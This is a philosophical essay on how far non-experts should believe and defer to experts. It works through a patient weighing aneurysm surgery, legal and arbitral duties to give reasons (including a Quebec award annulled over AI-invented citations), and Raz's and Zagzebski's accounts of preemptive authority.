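# How much authority experts should have over non-experts, and when a non-expert may override them

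## What it means to give an expert authority

Nobody can master more than a handful of fields. People lack the time and often the ability, as Levy (2024) points out in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. So everyone relies on other people's judgement about bridges, medicines and tax law, usually without being able to check it. The authority experts gain from this reliance concerns how far other people ought to believe them, and whether other people ought ever to do as they decide. Philosophers disagree about both.

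A scan shows that a man in his seventies has an abdominal aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the wall of the main artery where it runs through the belly. It measures 5.8 centimetres, but he feels well. A surgeon recommends open repair, which means making a long cut in his abdomen and mending the artery with a graft.

He can find out a good deal for himself. According to NHS England's *Making a decision about abdominal aortic aneurysm (AAA)* (2024), a booklet for patients in his position, about 3 people in 100 die in hospital shortly after open repair, and recovery usually takes at least three to six months. A burst aneurysm is usually fatal, but most people who have an aneurysm do not die of it. The operation will not make him feel any healthier. He would most like to know how likely a burst is, but for aneurysms of 5.5 centimetres or more, the studies are too limited for anyone to say. In men whose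 aneurysms measured 5.0 to 5.4 centimetres, fewer than 1 in 100 burst each year, and the risk rises with the aneurysm's size.

He cannot check the surgeon's reasoning. Part of it is standard practice, which is to repair aneurysms above 5.5 centimetres, as the English guideline body explains in NICE's *Rationale and impact*. The rest is her reading of scans that mean nothing to him and her estimate of how well his heart and kidneys would stand the operation. He has no formula to test that estimate. NICE's committee found that none of the available scoring tools predicted the results of surgery accurately enough, and advised clinicians not to use them. So she is asking him to trust her judgement, and he is the one who could die, during surgery or at home, if it is bad.

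### Experts and non-experts

An expert is a person or system substantially more reliable than the other party on the questions at issue. The non-expert relies on the expert and is less reliable on those questions, however skilled he is in other fields. In this story, the patient would still be the non-expert if he were a judge or a professor of dermatology. The surgeon is the expert when she treats him, but she is a non-expert when she takes her car to the garage.

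Philosophers usually define an expert by comparison with the general public. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, counts someone as an expert in a field if she has more true beliefs and fewer false ones about it than the vast majority of people, and also has the skill to work out answers to new questions. He adds a minimum standard, because being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public does not make anyone an expert. Grundmann, in *Experts*, illustrates the point with two historical figures. Ptolemy was an expert astronomer in his own time, though schoolchildren now know things about the solar system that he did not. Franz Gall, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, was never an expert in this, however many people believed he was. Someone can easily have a reputation for expertise without being an expert, which matters a great deal to people who have only reputation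 to go on.

If experts were defined by reliability alone, a person could be an expert in a subject he knows little about. Grundmann imagines Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but can quickly get the answer to any question from a friend who is a world-famous mathematician. Max's answers are nearly always right, but Grundmann denies that he is an expert, since he cannot reason from the mathematical evidence himself. Grundmann proposes that an expert must have both more evidence than most people and more skill in using it. The difference matters mainly when somebody wants Max to explain why an answer is right, rather than just give the answer.

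The phrase "on the questions at issue" also limits an expert's authority. Popowicz, in *The Epistemic Authority of Practice*, contrasts asking the physicist Peter Higgs about subatomic particles with asking a doctor about one's own illness. A layperson has nothing to contribute to the physics, but a patient has symptoms that only he can feel and preferences, such as whether he would take a shorter life in better health over a longer one in worse. Whether an aneurysm will burst is a question for the surgeon. Whether the patient should have the operation depends partly on what months of convalescence are worth to him, and on that she is no more reliable than he is and probably less.

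### Authority over belief and authority over action

Theoretical authority gives others reason to believe what one says, while practical authority gives them a duty to do what one decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives a doctor making a diagnosis as an example of theoretical authority. If a legislature has any authority when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, that authority is practical. Drivers must then keep to 55 because the legislature chose it, and they need not believe that 55 is more correct than 54. Star and Delmas, in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, think it best to start by saying only that practical authority concerns action where other authority concerns belief, and to leave the question of where it comes from for later.

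Either kind of authority can exist without the other. Dowding (2023), in *Ethical Expertise and Moral Authority*, describes commissions that advise governments on matters such as animal experiments. Ministers respect the commissions' knowledge but often depart from their advice, because the decision and the responsibility for it belong to the government. A hospital's ethics committee, by contrast, can stop a piece of research, and Dowding argues that this power comes from its legal and institutional place, not from any special insight into right and wrong. He also notes that a group may do better with a coordinator even when its members doubt that the coordinator knows more than they do.

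The surgeon has theoretical authority over the patient, but whether she also has practical authority over him is a separate question. The argument "she knows best, so do as she says" infers a duty for him from a fact about what she knows, and it needs a further premise to connect the two.

If the patient does not simply go along with the expert, he might disbelieve her and conclude that the aneurysm is less dangerous than she thinks. He might refuse what she proposes, so that it is not done. Or he might override her by putting his own decision in place of hers, against her advice.

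A patient can accept every figure his doctor gives him and still prefer the risk of leaving his artery untreated. NHS England tells patients that having no treatment is always an option and that they can change their minds up to the day of the operation. A patient may also privately doubt the diagnosis but have the surgery because his family is frightened.

A patient can refuse an operation by staying at home, but to override the surgeon's advice about which operation to have, he needs her to act. Suppose he has read about the other operation, in which the surgeon passes a graft up through the arteries from a small cut in each groin. It looks attractive because, by NHS England's figures, about 1 person in 100 dies in hospital shortly afterwards, compared with 3 in 100 after open repair, and patients usually go home within three days. The surgeon advises against it because 33 in 100 of the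 people who had this operation needed further procedures within fifteen years, compared with 15 in 100 after open repair, and NICE judged that its later harms outweigh its early benefits for people who could have either. If the patient insists on it anyway, he is asking her to perform an operation she believes is the wrong one.

### Hardwig's argument for not thinking for oneself

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig 1985) gives the classic argument that a non-expert should believe an expert, and that in such cases it is irrational for him to make up his own mind.

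Suppose a surgeon has good evidence that a patient's aneurysm is dangerous, and the patient has none. The patient still has good reason to think the surgeon has such evidence, because she trained for years and has carried out the kind of inquiry that produces it. Hardwig holds that this gives the patient a good reason to believe what she believes. On his view, though, that reason is not evidence about the aneurysm. Hearing the surgeon's opinion doesn't strengthen the case that the aneurysm is dangerous; it only tells the patient that someone knowledgeable has looked into it. Other philosophers would call that evidence. Hardwig admits the point is open to dispute, and says most of his argument survives as long as they grant that the patient's reasons depend on the surgeon's.

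Hardwig says that the patient's belief is rational even if the patient cannot carry out the inquiry, judge its merits, or even understand it. He argues that if rational belief required having the evidence oneself, most of what people believe in any complex society would be irrational, and people would become less rational as their society found out more, which seems absurd.

A person can stop depending on a particular expert by learning enough to judge for himself, as a patient might by reading about his illness. But someone who tried to do this with every expert would end up with crude and untested opinions about nearly everything. Hardwig traces the old ideal of thinking for oneself to Kant and calls it romantic.

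Experts cannot do it either. Hardwig's example is a physics paper from the early 1980s with 99 authors, which reports 47 observations of short-lived particles. Building the equipment took about fifty person-years, and so did collecting the data. Many of the authors would not know how a given number in their own paper came about. The surgeon is in a similar but less extreme position, since she did not run the studies her advice rests on.

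The patient may raise good objections, but only someone with the surgeon's training can tell whether they are good, so in Hardwig's words "the final court of rational appeal belongs solely to one party." If the surgeon considers an objection and rejects it, the patient may have to accept that it fails even though it still seems right to him. But he may rationally decline to believe her if he has grounds to think that she is lying, has a stake in the outcome, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions count for more from a layperson than from a fellow surgeon, who can test the argument and has less need to worry about who is making it.

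Deferring to doctors does not guarantee that a patient will end up with the truth, and Hardwig does not claim that it does. Whole professions can be wrong. Surgeons have long operated on narrowed neck arteries in people without symptoms, to prevent strokes. The European Society of Cardiology reports that in the recent CREST-2 study, 3.7% of patients who had the operation had a stroke or died, as the trial counted those outcomes, compared with 5.3% of those on medical treatment alone. The difference was not statistically significant, though a parallel trial did find a benefit from stents. Someone who refused the operation years ago on a bad feeling may feel vindicated. On Hardwig's view, he was still unreasonable to disbelieve his doctors at the time, since he had nothing better than their opinion to go on. That seems right about his belief, but it does not settle whether he was unreasonable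 to refuse the operation. Hardwig limits his argument to propositions for which there is evidence, and claims about the worth of a quiet life without surgery are not obviously among them.

The argument assumes that a patient has good reason to think his surgeon is an expert, but the ignorance that makes him need an expert also makes it hard for him to recognize one. Hardwig acknowledges that a layperson can catch the more obvious quacks but would generally have to know what doctors know to confirm a suspicion that his doctor is incompetent. He can ask other doctors, but then he is relying on them. Hardwig treats this as a practical problem that arises only after the question of principle is settled. In his view, a patient with two conflicting opinions is in a painful position but still should not diagnose himself. This is logically fair but offers the patient little comfort. Hardwig also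 concedes that rational deference is impossible where people have no way of finding out who the experts are, so much depends on how often that happens.

Goldman recounts that in Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether anyone but a doctor could tell a real doctor from a pretender. Goldman thinks Hardwig gives up on this question too early. Someone whose eyes are closed has some reason to believe a man describing the passing cars, but loses that reason on opening them and seeing that the man is blindfolded. Noticing the blindfold takes no knowledge of cars. Similarly, a patient may have reasons to trust one surgeon over another, drawn from things he can observe, such as her record, without having any of her reasons for her views about aneurysms. Goldman claims only that this is possible, not that it is easy, and how well people manage it is partly an empirical question.

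### Where the positions part

The main positions on expert authority differ on what the non-expert should believe once the expert has spoken, who decides what to do, and what explanation the expert owes. On the third question, NICE wants clinicians to explain the balance of benefits and risks so that patients can make an informed decision. But if Hardwig is right, a patient cannot use the explanation to check whether the surgeon has the medicine right, so it must be valuable for another reason, perhaps because it lets him fit the surgeon's advice to what he cares about.

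On one view, how much a surgeon must explain depends on the job she is doing for the patient. A second view is that the patient should defer to her completely on questions within her field, so that her judgement replaces his own reasons instead of being added to them (philosophers call such a judgement a preemptive reason). On the total evidence view, her advice is strong evidence that he should weigh with everything else he knows. A fourth view is that the person affected should decide, however much less he knows, because he has to live with the result. The last view is that the decision should be divided on general grounds, such as who bears the outcome. Similarly, in *Shared decision making for elective abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery* (Swart and McCarthy, 2019), specialists judge whether a repair is technically possible and the patient says what matters most to him.

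These five accounts do not all answer the same question, though people often argue as if they did. Complete deference and the total evidence view conflict about what to believe, so a patient cannot follow both. Neither settles who decides whether to go ahead with treatment. A man with an aneurysm could defer completely to his surgeon's judgement on every medical point, hold that the decision is still his, and refuse the operation without contradicting himself.

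## The view that the expert's role decides how much must be explained

On the view that the expert's role decides how much must be explained, what experts owe someone depends on what they are doing for her and whether she asked for it. A mechanic who replaces the brakes on a surgeon's car doesn't have to tell her how he did it, but if she refuses to pay and he sues, a judge who orders her to pay has to tell her why. Both the mechanic and the judge know more than she does about the matter in front of them, so the gap in knowledge can't explain the difference.

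Anyone who holds this view needs a list of roles. Popowicz describes epistemic authorities as people who give others access to a practice of inquiry that those others could not take part in themselves, and he thinks authorities can play many different roles in people's lives. The five roles discussed here (judge, arbitrator, counsellor, coach and tradesperson) are a convenient way to sort cases. They do not come from Popowicz or any established theory, and another list might do as well.

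### The judge

A judge has authority over people who did not choose her. The claimant chose to go to court, but the defendant is there because somebody sued him. Her authority is practical, in that the loser must pay whether or not she has convinced him. He can't dismiss her as he could dismiss his lawyer. To get her ruling overturned, he has to persuade a higher court that she was wrong.

A judge has to explain her decision mainly so that an appeal court can review it. The court cannot find a mistake in a decision that states only who won and how much money they are owed. British law applies the same reasoning to arbitrators in workplace disputes. Under *The ACAS Arbitration Scheme (Great Britain) Order 2004*, if a case goes to appeal and the arbitrator's reasons are missing or too brief for the court to consider it properly, the court may order him to give as much detail as it needs to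 do so.

An explanation can protect a non-expert who is unable to judge it, provided a second expert judges it for him. The loser of a court case may not be able to follow the judgment, and Hardwig's argument applies to him as much as to a patient, since it takes legal training to tell whether a point of law is sound. But he can take the judge's reasons to another lawyer, who can tell him whether an appeal is worth the money.

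Reasons may also matter to people who never appeal. In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court held that written reasons contribute significantly to transparency and trust in the judicial process, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The court also held, as Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* reports, that a judicial decision gets its legitimacy from the decision-maker's own reasoning, not from a justification supplied from outside. So if a judge gave no reasons, a law professor could not repair the judgment by writing an excellent defence of it. The argument from trust is weaker than the argument from appeals, because a judge who writes well might win more trust than she deserves, whereas an appeal court needs something to review whether or not people trust the judge.

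Juries are a difficult case for this view. In England and the United States, a jury can convict people without giving reasons, even though they did not choose to be tried. A defender of the view can reply that jurors are not experts and that their authority comes from being ordinary people. That seems fair, but it implies that an imposed decision does not always require reasons. A judge's duty to give reasons must then come partly from her claim to know the law better than the people she judges.

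### The arbitrator

Two sides in a dispute can agree to ask a private person, called an arbitrator, for a decision that ends it, instead of going to court. Under England's *Arbitration Act 1996*, the arbitrator's decision, called the award, is final and binding unless the two sides agree otherwise. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz uses the arbitrator as his model of an authority whose decision replaces people's own reasons.

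Because the parties set up the arrangement, they can also decide how much explanation it requires. The Act requires an award to contain reasons unless it records a settlement or the parties have agreed to do without them. The parties may also ask for a decision on some basis other than the law. Two merchants disputing a shipment of cocoa might well prefer a quick decision from someone who knows cocoa to a long explanation.

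Under section 69 of the *Arbitration Act 1996*, a party can normally appeal to the court on a question of law, but parties who agree that the arbitrator need not give reasons also give up that appeal. This makes sense, because a court could hardly review legal reasoning that nobody wrote down.

According to New Law Journal, the parties can contract out of the appeal on law, but not out of two other grounds of challenge. One of these is "serious irregularity affecting the tribunal, the proceedings or the award," in the statutory wording quoted in a judgment that The National Archives publishes. So the parties can accept the risk that their arbitrator misreads the law, but they keep the right to challenge a serious irregularity in how he handled the case.

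Where the duty to give reasons does apply, breaking it has mild consequences. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Failure to give reasons* notes that the Act mentions no sanction. An award without reasons is probably still valid, and a party who wants reasons has to apply to the court. The Supreme Court of Tasmania took the same view in 2001.

The Quebec ruling gives arbitrators another reason to explain themselves. A company that provided accommodation for adults, and the association that represented it, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from the public health authority. Their contract allowed 90 days for written notice of a disagreement, but the association gave notice nearly three years after the authority refused to pay. The arbitrator upheld the deadline and dismissed the claim. However, an AI tool had invented every legal citation in his award, and the court set the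 award aside. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) describes this as the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

According to Wolters Kluwer, the court held that people who go to arbitration choose their own decision-maker and are entitled to a reasoned decision from him personally. This arbitrator had based his award on authorities he never checked, so in effect he had let something else decide. The court could annul the award on this ground without finding that he was wrong about the deadline. An isolated false citation would not have been enough, but the invented authorities were central to this award. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

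The arbitrator's reasons were evidence of whether he had done the work the parties picked him to do. If they had agreed to an award without reasons, it would have contained no citations to look up, and quite possibly nobody would have found out. Under the Act, people who waive reasons to save time give up the appeal on law, but they also lose a way of catching an arbitrator who has not done his job.

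### The AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association, a not-for-profit that administers private dispute resolution, offers what it calls an AI arbitrator. It opened the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Both sides must agree to use it.

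The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) set out the procedure. Each side submits its case in writing, the software summarizes the submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries. The software selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster, then drafts an award with "brief reasoning", which the arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite before signing. The association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* describes the award as the human arbitrator's own and makes him responsible for finding and correcting any faults in it.

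The value of his signature depends on how closely he reviews the draft. Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* points out that the association has published no firm guidance on this. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell what he changed. Under the rules, they agree not to call him or the association's staff to testify in any lawsuit about the case. Once he has issued the award, they have ten business days to request corrections of clerical, typographical or calculation errors, but he can't reconsider the claims. A party who suspected that he had signed without reading the draft would therefore have very little evidence to show a court.

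The Quebec court valued the parties' freedom to choose the person who would decide. In the American scheme, the parties choose a procedure and software selects the person, though the American Arbitration Association will replace that person if a party objects on grounds such as bias. On the role view this may be acceptable, because the parties expressly consent to a preliminary decision by AI, which the parties in Quebec had not done. They may also benefit, since the association reports that cases in early testing finished 20 to 25% faster and cost at least 35% less. Wary parties can agree at the start that the award will only be advisory.

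It is hard to say how well any of this works. *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it.

### The counsellor

A counsellor helps someone make his own decision. In this sense, lawyers and financial advisers are counsellors, as are doctors when they recommend a treatment. The client has asked for help in understanding his position, and he can ignore the advice or go elsewhere, though someone halfway through a trial may find it hard to change lawyers.

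Suppose a company fires a woman and then offers her money to settle her complaint. Her lawyer can estimate her chances at trial and what she might win, but only the client knows how badly she needs money this year, or how much it would mean to her to hear a judge say that she was wronged. A lawyer who advises settling is guessing about these things, and the client can't correct the guess if she hears only the conclusion, so each has to explain her reasons to the other.

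Minnesota State's *Upholding client autonomy*, a chapter from a professional ethics textbook, bases the counsellor's duties on the idea that people should set their own plans in life. It advises professionals to offer several options, including going without professional help, and to explain the consequences of each. It warns that clients who do not understand their options tend to choose whatever is common or familiar. If that is true, an adviser can steer a client without lying, by describing one option warmly and in detail and leaving the others unfamiliar.

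Some clients, such as young children and seriously impaired adults, can't decide for themselves. According to the textbook, a guardian should give consent for them, but the professional should still find out what they would prefer and take it into account. For example, a child in a custody case does not choose where to live, but the judge will usually consider what the child wants.

Giving people information is only part of an expert's job. In a 2014 case about orders not to resuscitate a patient, the Court of Appeal in England found that doctors' duty to consult involves discussing the patient's wishes and feelings where practicable. Delacroix (2021), in *Professional Responsibility*, wants courts to extend this duty to other professionals, including lawyers and teachers. She argues that clients may have plenty of leaflets and websites but still have no say in how the professional understands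 their case. Doctors must also disclose certain risks, but they could disclose all of them without asking the patient anything.

### The coach

A coach's client wants to be able to do something himself. The coach sets him exercises, and if all goes well he eventually stops needing her. A chess teacher who whispered the best moves to her pupil during a tournament would help him win some games but teach him almost nothing. The coach's reasoning is therefore part of what the client is paying for.

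An expert whose role is to coach should sometimes withhold the answer. A mathematics teacher may be doing her job when she doesn't tell a pupil the value of x, whereas a lawyer who knows which settlement is better fails her client if she doesn't tell him. The Minnesota State textbook treats thinking for oneself as the result of practice. Students need regular chances to sort through conflicting information and judge how reliable its sources are, and they lose that practice if a teacher does the sorting for them.

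In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) think that coaches and teachers can usually put their judgement into words, but only approximately. Rousse and Scapini rely on Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus's theory of skill, in which beginners follow explicit rules and experts respond to familiar situations without deliberating. For example, a new nurse works through a checklist of vital signs, while an experienced nurse notices a change in the patient's breathing or colour, often before the monitors register anything.

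If the Dreyfus account is right, an experienced nurse has to teach a new one with rules she no longer uses, because describing her own thinking isn't enough. The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that the account badly underrates the part that analysis and search play in expert thinking. If he is right, experts can report more of their thinking than the account allows. But a coach's explanation has to help the learner, whether or not it describes how she herself thinks. A golf teacher might tell a pupil to imagine swinging a bucket of water, even if she hasn't used that image herself for thirty years. By contrast, it would be a scandal if a judge gave reasons that had nothing to do with how she reached her decision.

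It isn't always clear whether someone has a coach or has simply bought a result. Rousse and Scapini describe how the eight-year-old daughter of one of them made a complete song in an afternoon, using ChatGPT for the words and a program called Suno for the music. The song was on Spotify within hours, and a friend asked whether she had actually learned anything. Rousse and Scapini concede that a runner gets faster in carbon-plated shoes without learning anything from the shoes. But they think the girl learned how to guide the software and how to tell when the words captured what she meant, though they accept that she did not gain musical expertise in the traditional sense.

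The afternoon was a success if she wanted a song. The recording on Spotify is poor evidence that she can write songs, though, and if that was her aim, it would be better to see what she could do without the software.

An adult who is tired of his piano teacher can stop going, but most schoolchildren can't leave their teachers. A schoolteacher marking an exam is closer to a judge than a coach, and a child who fails has a claim to know why.

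### The tradesperson

A tradesperson sells a finished result. The customer decides whether to buy it, and the tradesperson decides how to produce it. Someone who hires a roofer wants to keep the rain out. He needs to know what he is getting, what it costs, what could go wrong and who will pay if it does. He doesn't need to know how to overlap slates, and making the roofer explain it to every customer would only raise the price.

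Delacroix describes the safeguards that usually apply to expert services of this kind, from car repair to scuba diving. They cover how experts are accredited and what remedies customers have when the service turns out badly, and they sometimes require the expert to disclose risks in advance. Customers need these safeguards because, as she points out, a fraudulent guide is dangerous on an unknown mountain, even though climbing it without a guide is reckless.

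Leaving the method unexplained makes sense only if the customer can check the result or claim for defects. She can see that a roof leaks, but a bad brake repair is harder to detect because the brakes may work well until the day they fail. The worst case is a mechanic who replaces a part that had nothing wrong with it. The car runs well afterwards, as it would have anyway, so the owner doesn't know he has cheated her. A guarantee protects her against bad repairs but not unnecessary ones. To catch those, she would need to hear why he thought the part was worn, and probably ask another mechanic whether that was true.

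The decision to repair an aneurysm is even harder to check. If a man lives for ten years after the operation, nobody can tell whether his artery would have burst without it. If he dies during surgery, a guarantee is no use to him. A good recovery is evidence that the surgeon's stitches held, but it doesn't show that the patient needed the operation.

A customer who has to answer to somebody else for a product also needs a way to examine it, because he cannot check or vouch for it otherwise. The Quebec arbitrator treated his AI tool like a tradesperson who had delivered finished work. But the parties had a right to reasons from him, so he needed legal reasons that he had checked and could defend. Rousse and Scapini similarly say that people who delegate professional work to AI have to verify the result, vouch for it and answer for what goes wrong.

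The table compares the five roles.

| Role | Who decides | What the non-expert asked for | What the expert should explain, and why | How the non-expert can get out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The judge | Often nothing, since a defendant did not choose to be there | The grounds of the decision, so that a higher court can review it | By appealing |
| Arbitrator | The arbitrator, by the parties' agreement | A final end to the dispute | The grounds of the decision, unless the parties agree to do without them | By a challenge in court on narrow grounds |
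| Counsellor | The client | Help with his own decision | The options, their consequences and the assumptions behind the advice, so that he can correct them | By rejecting the advice or leaving |
| Coach | The coach chooses the exercises, and the learner chooses whether to carry on | A skill of his own | Whatever helps him learn, which may mean holding back the answer | By giving up the lessons, unless they are compulsory |
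| Tradesperson | The customer chooses what to buy, and the tradesperson chooses the method | A finished result | Specification, price, risks and guarantee, so that he can compare offers and claim for defects | By going elsewhere before the work, or claiming afterwards |

### One surgeon in several roles

The table gives each expert one role, but a surgeon may play most of them in a single day. When a man has an aneurysm, she and her colleagues first judge whether a repair is technically possible. If they think it isn't, he can't overrule them, and the best he can do is take their reasons to another hospital. If it is possible, she acts as his counsellor while they discuss whether it is worth the risk. During the operation she is more like a tradesperson, and she doesn't need to explain her stitches to him. She is also a coach to the trainee across the operating table, and she should explain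 them to the trainee.

So there is no single answer to what a surgeon has to explain. Defenders of the role view can respond by attaching roles to particular decisions rather than to people. But then someone, usually the expert, has to say which role applies to each decision.

The surgeon has a motive to choose the role that requires the least explanation, because explaining takes time and invites argument. The choice between open repair and passing a graft up through the groin depends partly on how the patient weighs the early risks against the later ones. If she presents it as a purely technical question, she makes a decision that was partly his to make, and he may never notice. The same thing can happen when a company sells an AI system as a tool and people use it as an adviser.

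Delacroix thinks professional duties in general have already drifted in this direction. Courts treat the gap in knowledge as what defines the relationship between professionals and clients, so they treat disclosure as the remedy. If that gap were all that mattered, an information sheet and a signature would be enough for both an operation and a mountain expedition. In her view, this encourages a "lowest common denominator" approach, in which a doctor owes a seriously ill patient much the same as a diving instructor owes a tourist.

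Delacroix would sort cases by what is at stake for the client. People often come to a professional when illness, prosecution or the loss of a job threatens to change how they see themselves and how others see them. Someone can become "the person who has cancer" overnight. A doctor or lawyer can help him keep some control over how he presents himself, or can take away what little he has left. She sees no such danger when a commercial lawyer advises on the purchase of a company, so that lawyer owes only what any expert supplier owes, which is less than a criminal lawyer owes.

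This is a serious objection to the role view, because both lawyers are counsellors yet owe their clients different things. But Delacroix's alternative works best at the extremes. A woman selling the firm her grandfather founded, with a commercial lawyer, might have more of herself at stake than a man contesting a minor charge with a criminal lawyer. Delacroix doubts that anyone can specify a professional's duties before engaging carefully with the particular client. That is humane, but it makes it hard for clients to know in advance what they are entitled to. She offers the duty to consult as a part of her account that courts could enforce.

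### Agreeing the role beforehand

Defenders of the role view can answer the charge that experts can pick whichever role suits them by requiring both sides to agree on the role beforehand. For example, a surgeon might say at the first appointment that she will tell the patient what can be done and he will decide whether it is worth doing. If she later books his operation without asking him, he can hold her to what she said.

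Arbitration suggests that this can work. Under the English Act, the arbitrator has to give reasons by default, and only the parties can release him from the duty. But a party can agree to something without giving it much thought. New Law Journal warns that some of the most commonly used sets of arbitration rules exclude the appeal on points of law, so a company can give up that appeal just by naming one of them in a contract. Companies have lawyers to read the rules for them, but a patient who tells his surgeon to "take care of the details" has nobody to tell him that this includes deciding whether he should have the operation at all.

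To choose the expert's role sensibly, a non-expert needs to know what he would be giving up, and often only the expert can tell him. So the expert has to begin as a counsellor, even if just for a few minutes, including with a patient who only wants an artery repaired. Once he understands that the decision is his, he may well ask her to do whatever she thinks best, which is quite different from her assuming from the start that he would want her to.

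An agreement also cannot cover everything. A surgeon may find something unexpected while the patient is unconscious, and they may not have discussed who decides in that case. A judge never agrees on her role with the people she judges, and giving reasons partly makes up for that. But explanation does more than make up for a lack of consent. A counsellor owes a great deal of it even to a client who chose her freely, because he needs her reasoning to use her advice.

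Some protections should probably remain whatever the non-expert agrees to. In English arbitration, for example, the parties cannot waive the right to challenge an award for serious irregularity. A patient can reasonably tell his surgeon to spare him the details, but that doesn't give her permission to be careless or to lie to him. And even if they agree that she will advise and he will decide, he still has to work out how far to believe her and what to do when her advice conflicts with his own opinion.

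## The case for deferring completely

Defenders of complete deference think that a patient who has good reason to regard his surgeon as an expert on aneurysms shouldn't weigh his own opinion against hers when they disagree, however sure he feels. Hardwig wrote mainly about people who have no evidence of their own, but most patients have a little, such as an article they have read or an uncle who lived to ninety with the same condition. The best-developed account of what they should do with that evidence comes from a theory of political authority.

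### Raz's arbitrator

Raz asks in *The Problem of Authority* what could justify subjecting one's will to another person's. His model is the arbitrator. Suppose two neighbours disagree about who should pay for a collapsed wall. One paid for the last repair, and the other owns the tree that knocked the wall down. They ask an arbitrator to decide, and she has to base her decision on facts like these, because they are the reasons that already apply to the neighbours. Her decision then replaces those reasons. If she rules against the neighbour who paid last time, he should pay because she decided that he should, and he can't withhold half the money on the ground that he paid before. She has already taken that into account, so he would be counting it twice. If both neighbours still acted on their own views, there would be no point in hiring her.

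Raz draws a general account from this case, which MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 10 Raz, "Authority and Justification"* breaks into three theses. The dependence thesis is that an authority should base its directives mainly on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The preemption thesis is that a directive replaces some of those reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. The normal justification thesis is that a parent, for example, normally has authority over a child if the child is likely to comply better with the reasons that apply to him by treating the parent's instructions as binding than by trying to follow those reasons himself. A small child whose parents tell him not to open the door to strangers will be safer if he obeys than if he judges each stranger himself.

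McMyler (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power* that, for Raz, the child may think about the stranger's friendly face but shouldn't act on it.

This kind of authority is limited and varies from person to person, so a government may have less authority over a pharmacologist than over her neighbours when it regulates medicines. MIT OpenCourseWare also notes that a directive replaces only the reasons it depends on. A surgeon's recommendation based on a man's scans and heart can't replace a reason she never considered, such as his daughter's wedding in six weeks.

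Raz adds that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate. Otherwise a patient could be bound to follow a brilliant surgeon he had no way of telling from a bad one. Placani objects to this condition partly because the normal justification thesis gives people reason only to act as if an authority were legitimate, which they can do without believing that it is.

Stephen Darwall has objected that people do not owe someone obedience just because they would do better by obeying her. This objection is a serious problem for a theory of who may give orders, but a much smaller one for a theory of whom to believe.

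### From action to belief

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski applies Raz's account to belief. In her version of the preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives another person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces that person's other reasons on the question. *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (Zagzebski 2014) gives two conditions, either of which justifies replacing one's reasons in this way.

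1. He conscientiously judges that he is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work out the answer himself.
2. He conscientiously judges that he is more likely to form a belief that will survive his own conscientious reflection by believing what the authority believes than by trying to work out the answer himself.

To judge conscientiously is to use one's faculties as well as one can to get the truth. Zagzebski adds the second condition because she thinks nobody can step outside his own mind to check his beliefs against the world. His only test is whether a belief holds up as he keeps thinking and learning. She wants to show that people who value their independence can still accept authority, including the teaching authority of the Catholic Church. In her view, someone who defers on his own best judgement is governing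 himself.

McMyler doubts that preemptive reasons for belief make sense. Raz's preemptive reasons are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. Acting on a reason is something a person does, so they can have a reason not to do it. But a reason for belief has to bear on whether something is true, and believing one thing because of another is not a claim that could be true or false.

Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers a way to avoid this problem. Suppose Fred sees some widgets that look red, and a trustworthy colleague tells him that a red light is shining on them. They still look red, but he can no longer use that as evidence of their colour. Philosophers call the colleague's information an undercutting defeater. Grundmann thinks an expert's judgement does the same to a layperson's evidence in the expert's field. If so, the patient only has to learn that his own evidence is unusable,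 and doesn't need a strange kind of reason about which reasons to base his beliefs on.

McMyler also points out that Zagzebski's conditions apply to thermometers and satellite navigation devices. A driver may be wise to take whichever exit the device indicates, but he isn't obeying anyone. McMyler concludes that authority must involve more than preemption, perhaps that a speaker takes some responsibility for what her listener comes to believe. But the lack of such responsibility doesn't weaken the driver's case for following the device, because that case rests entirely on how often the device is right.

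### The track-record argument

The main argument for complete deference is that experts are right more often than non-experts. Suppose a collector and a valuer each judge whether the same hundred paintings are genuine. The valuer is right 90% of the time and the collector 60%. Their errors are independent, meaning that the collector is no more likely to be wrong about the paintings the valuer misjudges than about the rest. On average, their answers will come out like this:

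| | Valuer right | Valuer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Collector right | 54 | 6 |
| Collector wrong | 36 | 4 |

The collector and the valuer disagree about 42 paintings, and the valuer is right about 36 of them, or 86%. So when the collector trusts his own judgment over hers, he has a one in seven chance of being right.

In a passage that Lackey quotes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Raz imagines someone who makes up his own mind first and then gives the expert's view some extra weight. The extra weight changes his answer in some cases but not in others. Suppose the collector still sides with himself about 14 of the 42 paintings, and is no better at judging those 14 than the others. He will be right about 2 of them, where the valuer would have been right about 12, so his total will be 80 instead of the 90 he would have got by copying her. Raz concludes that such a person can do as well as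 the expert only by letting the expert's judgement replace his own.

According to Lackey, Zagzebski's book supports complete deference with experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn to predict green every time, and are right 75% of the time. People predict green about 75% of the time, as if they could tell when red was coming. If they can't, they will be right only about 62.5% of the time.

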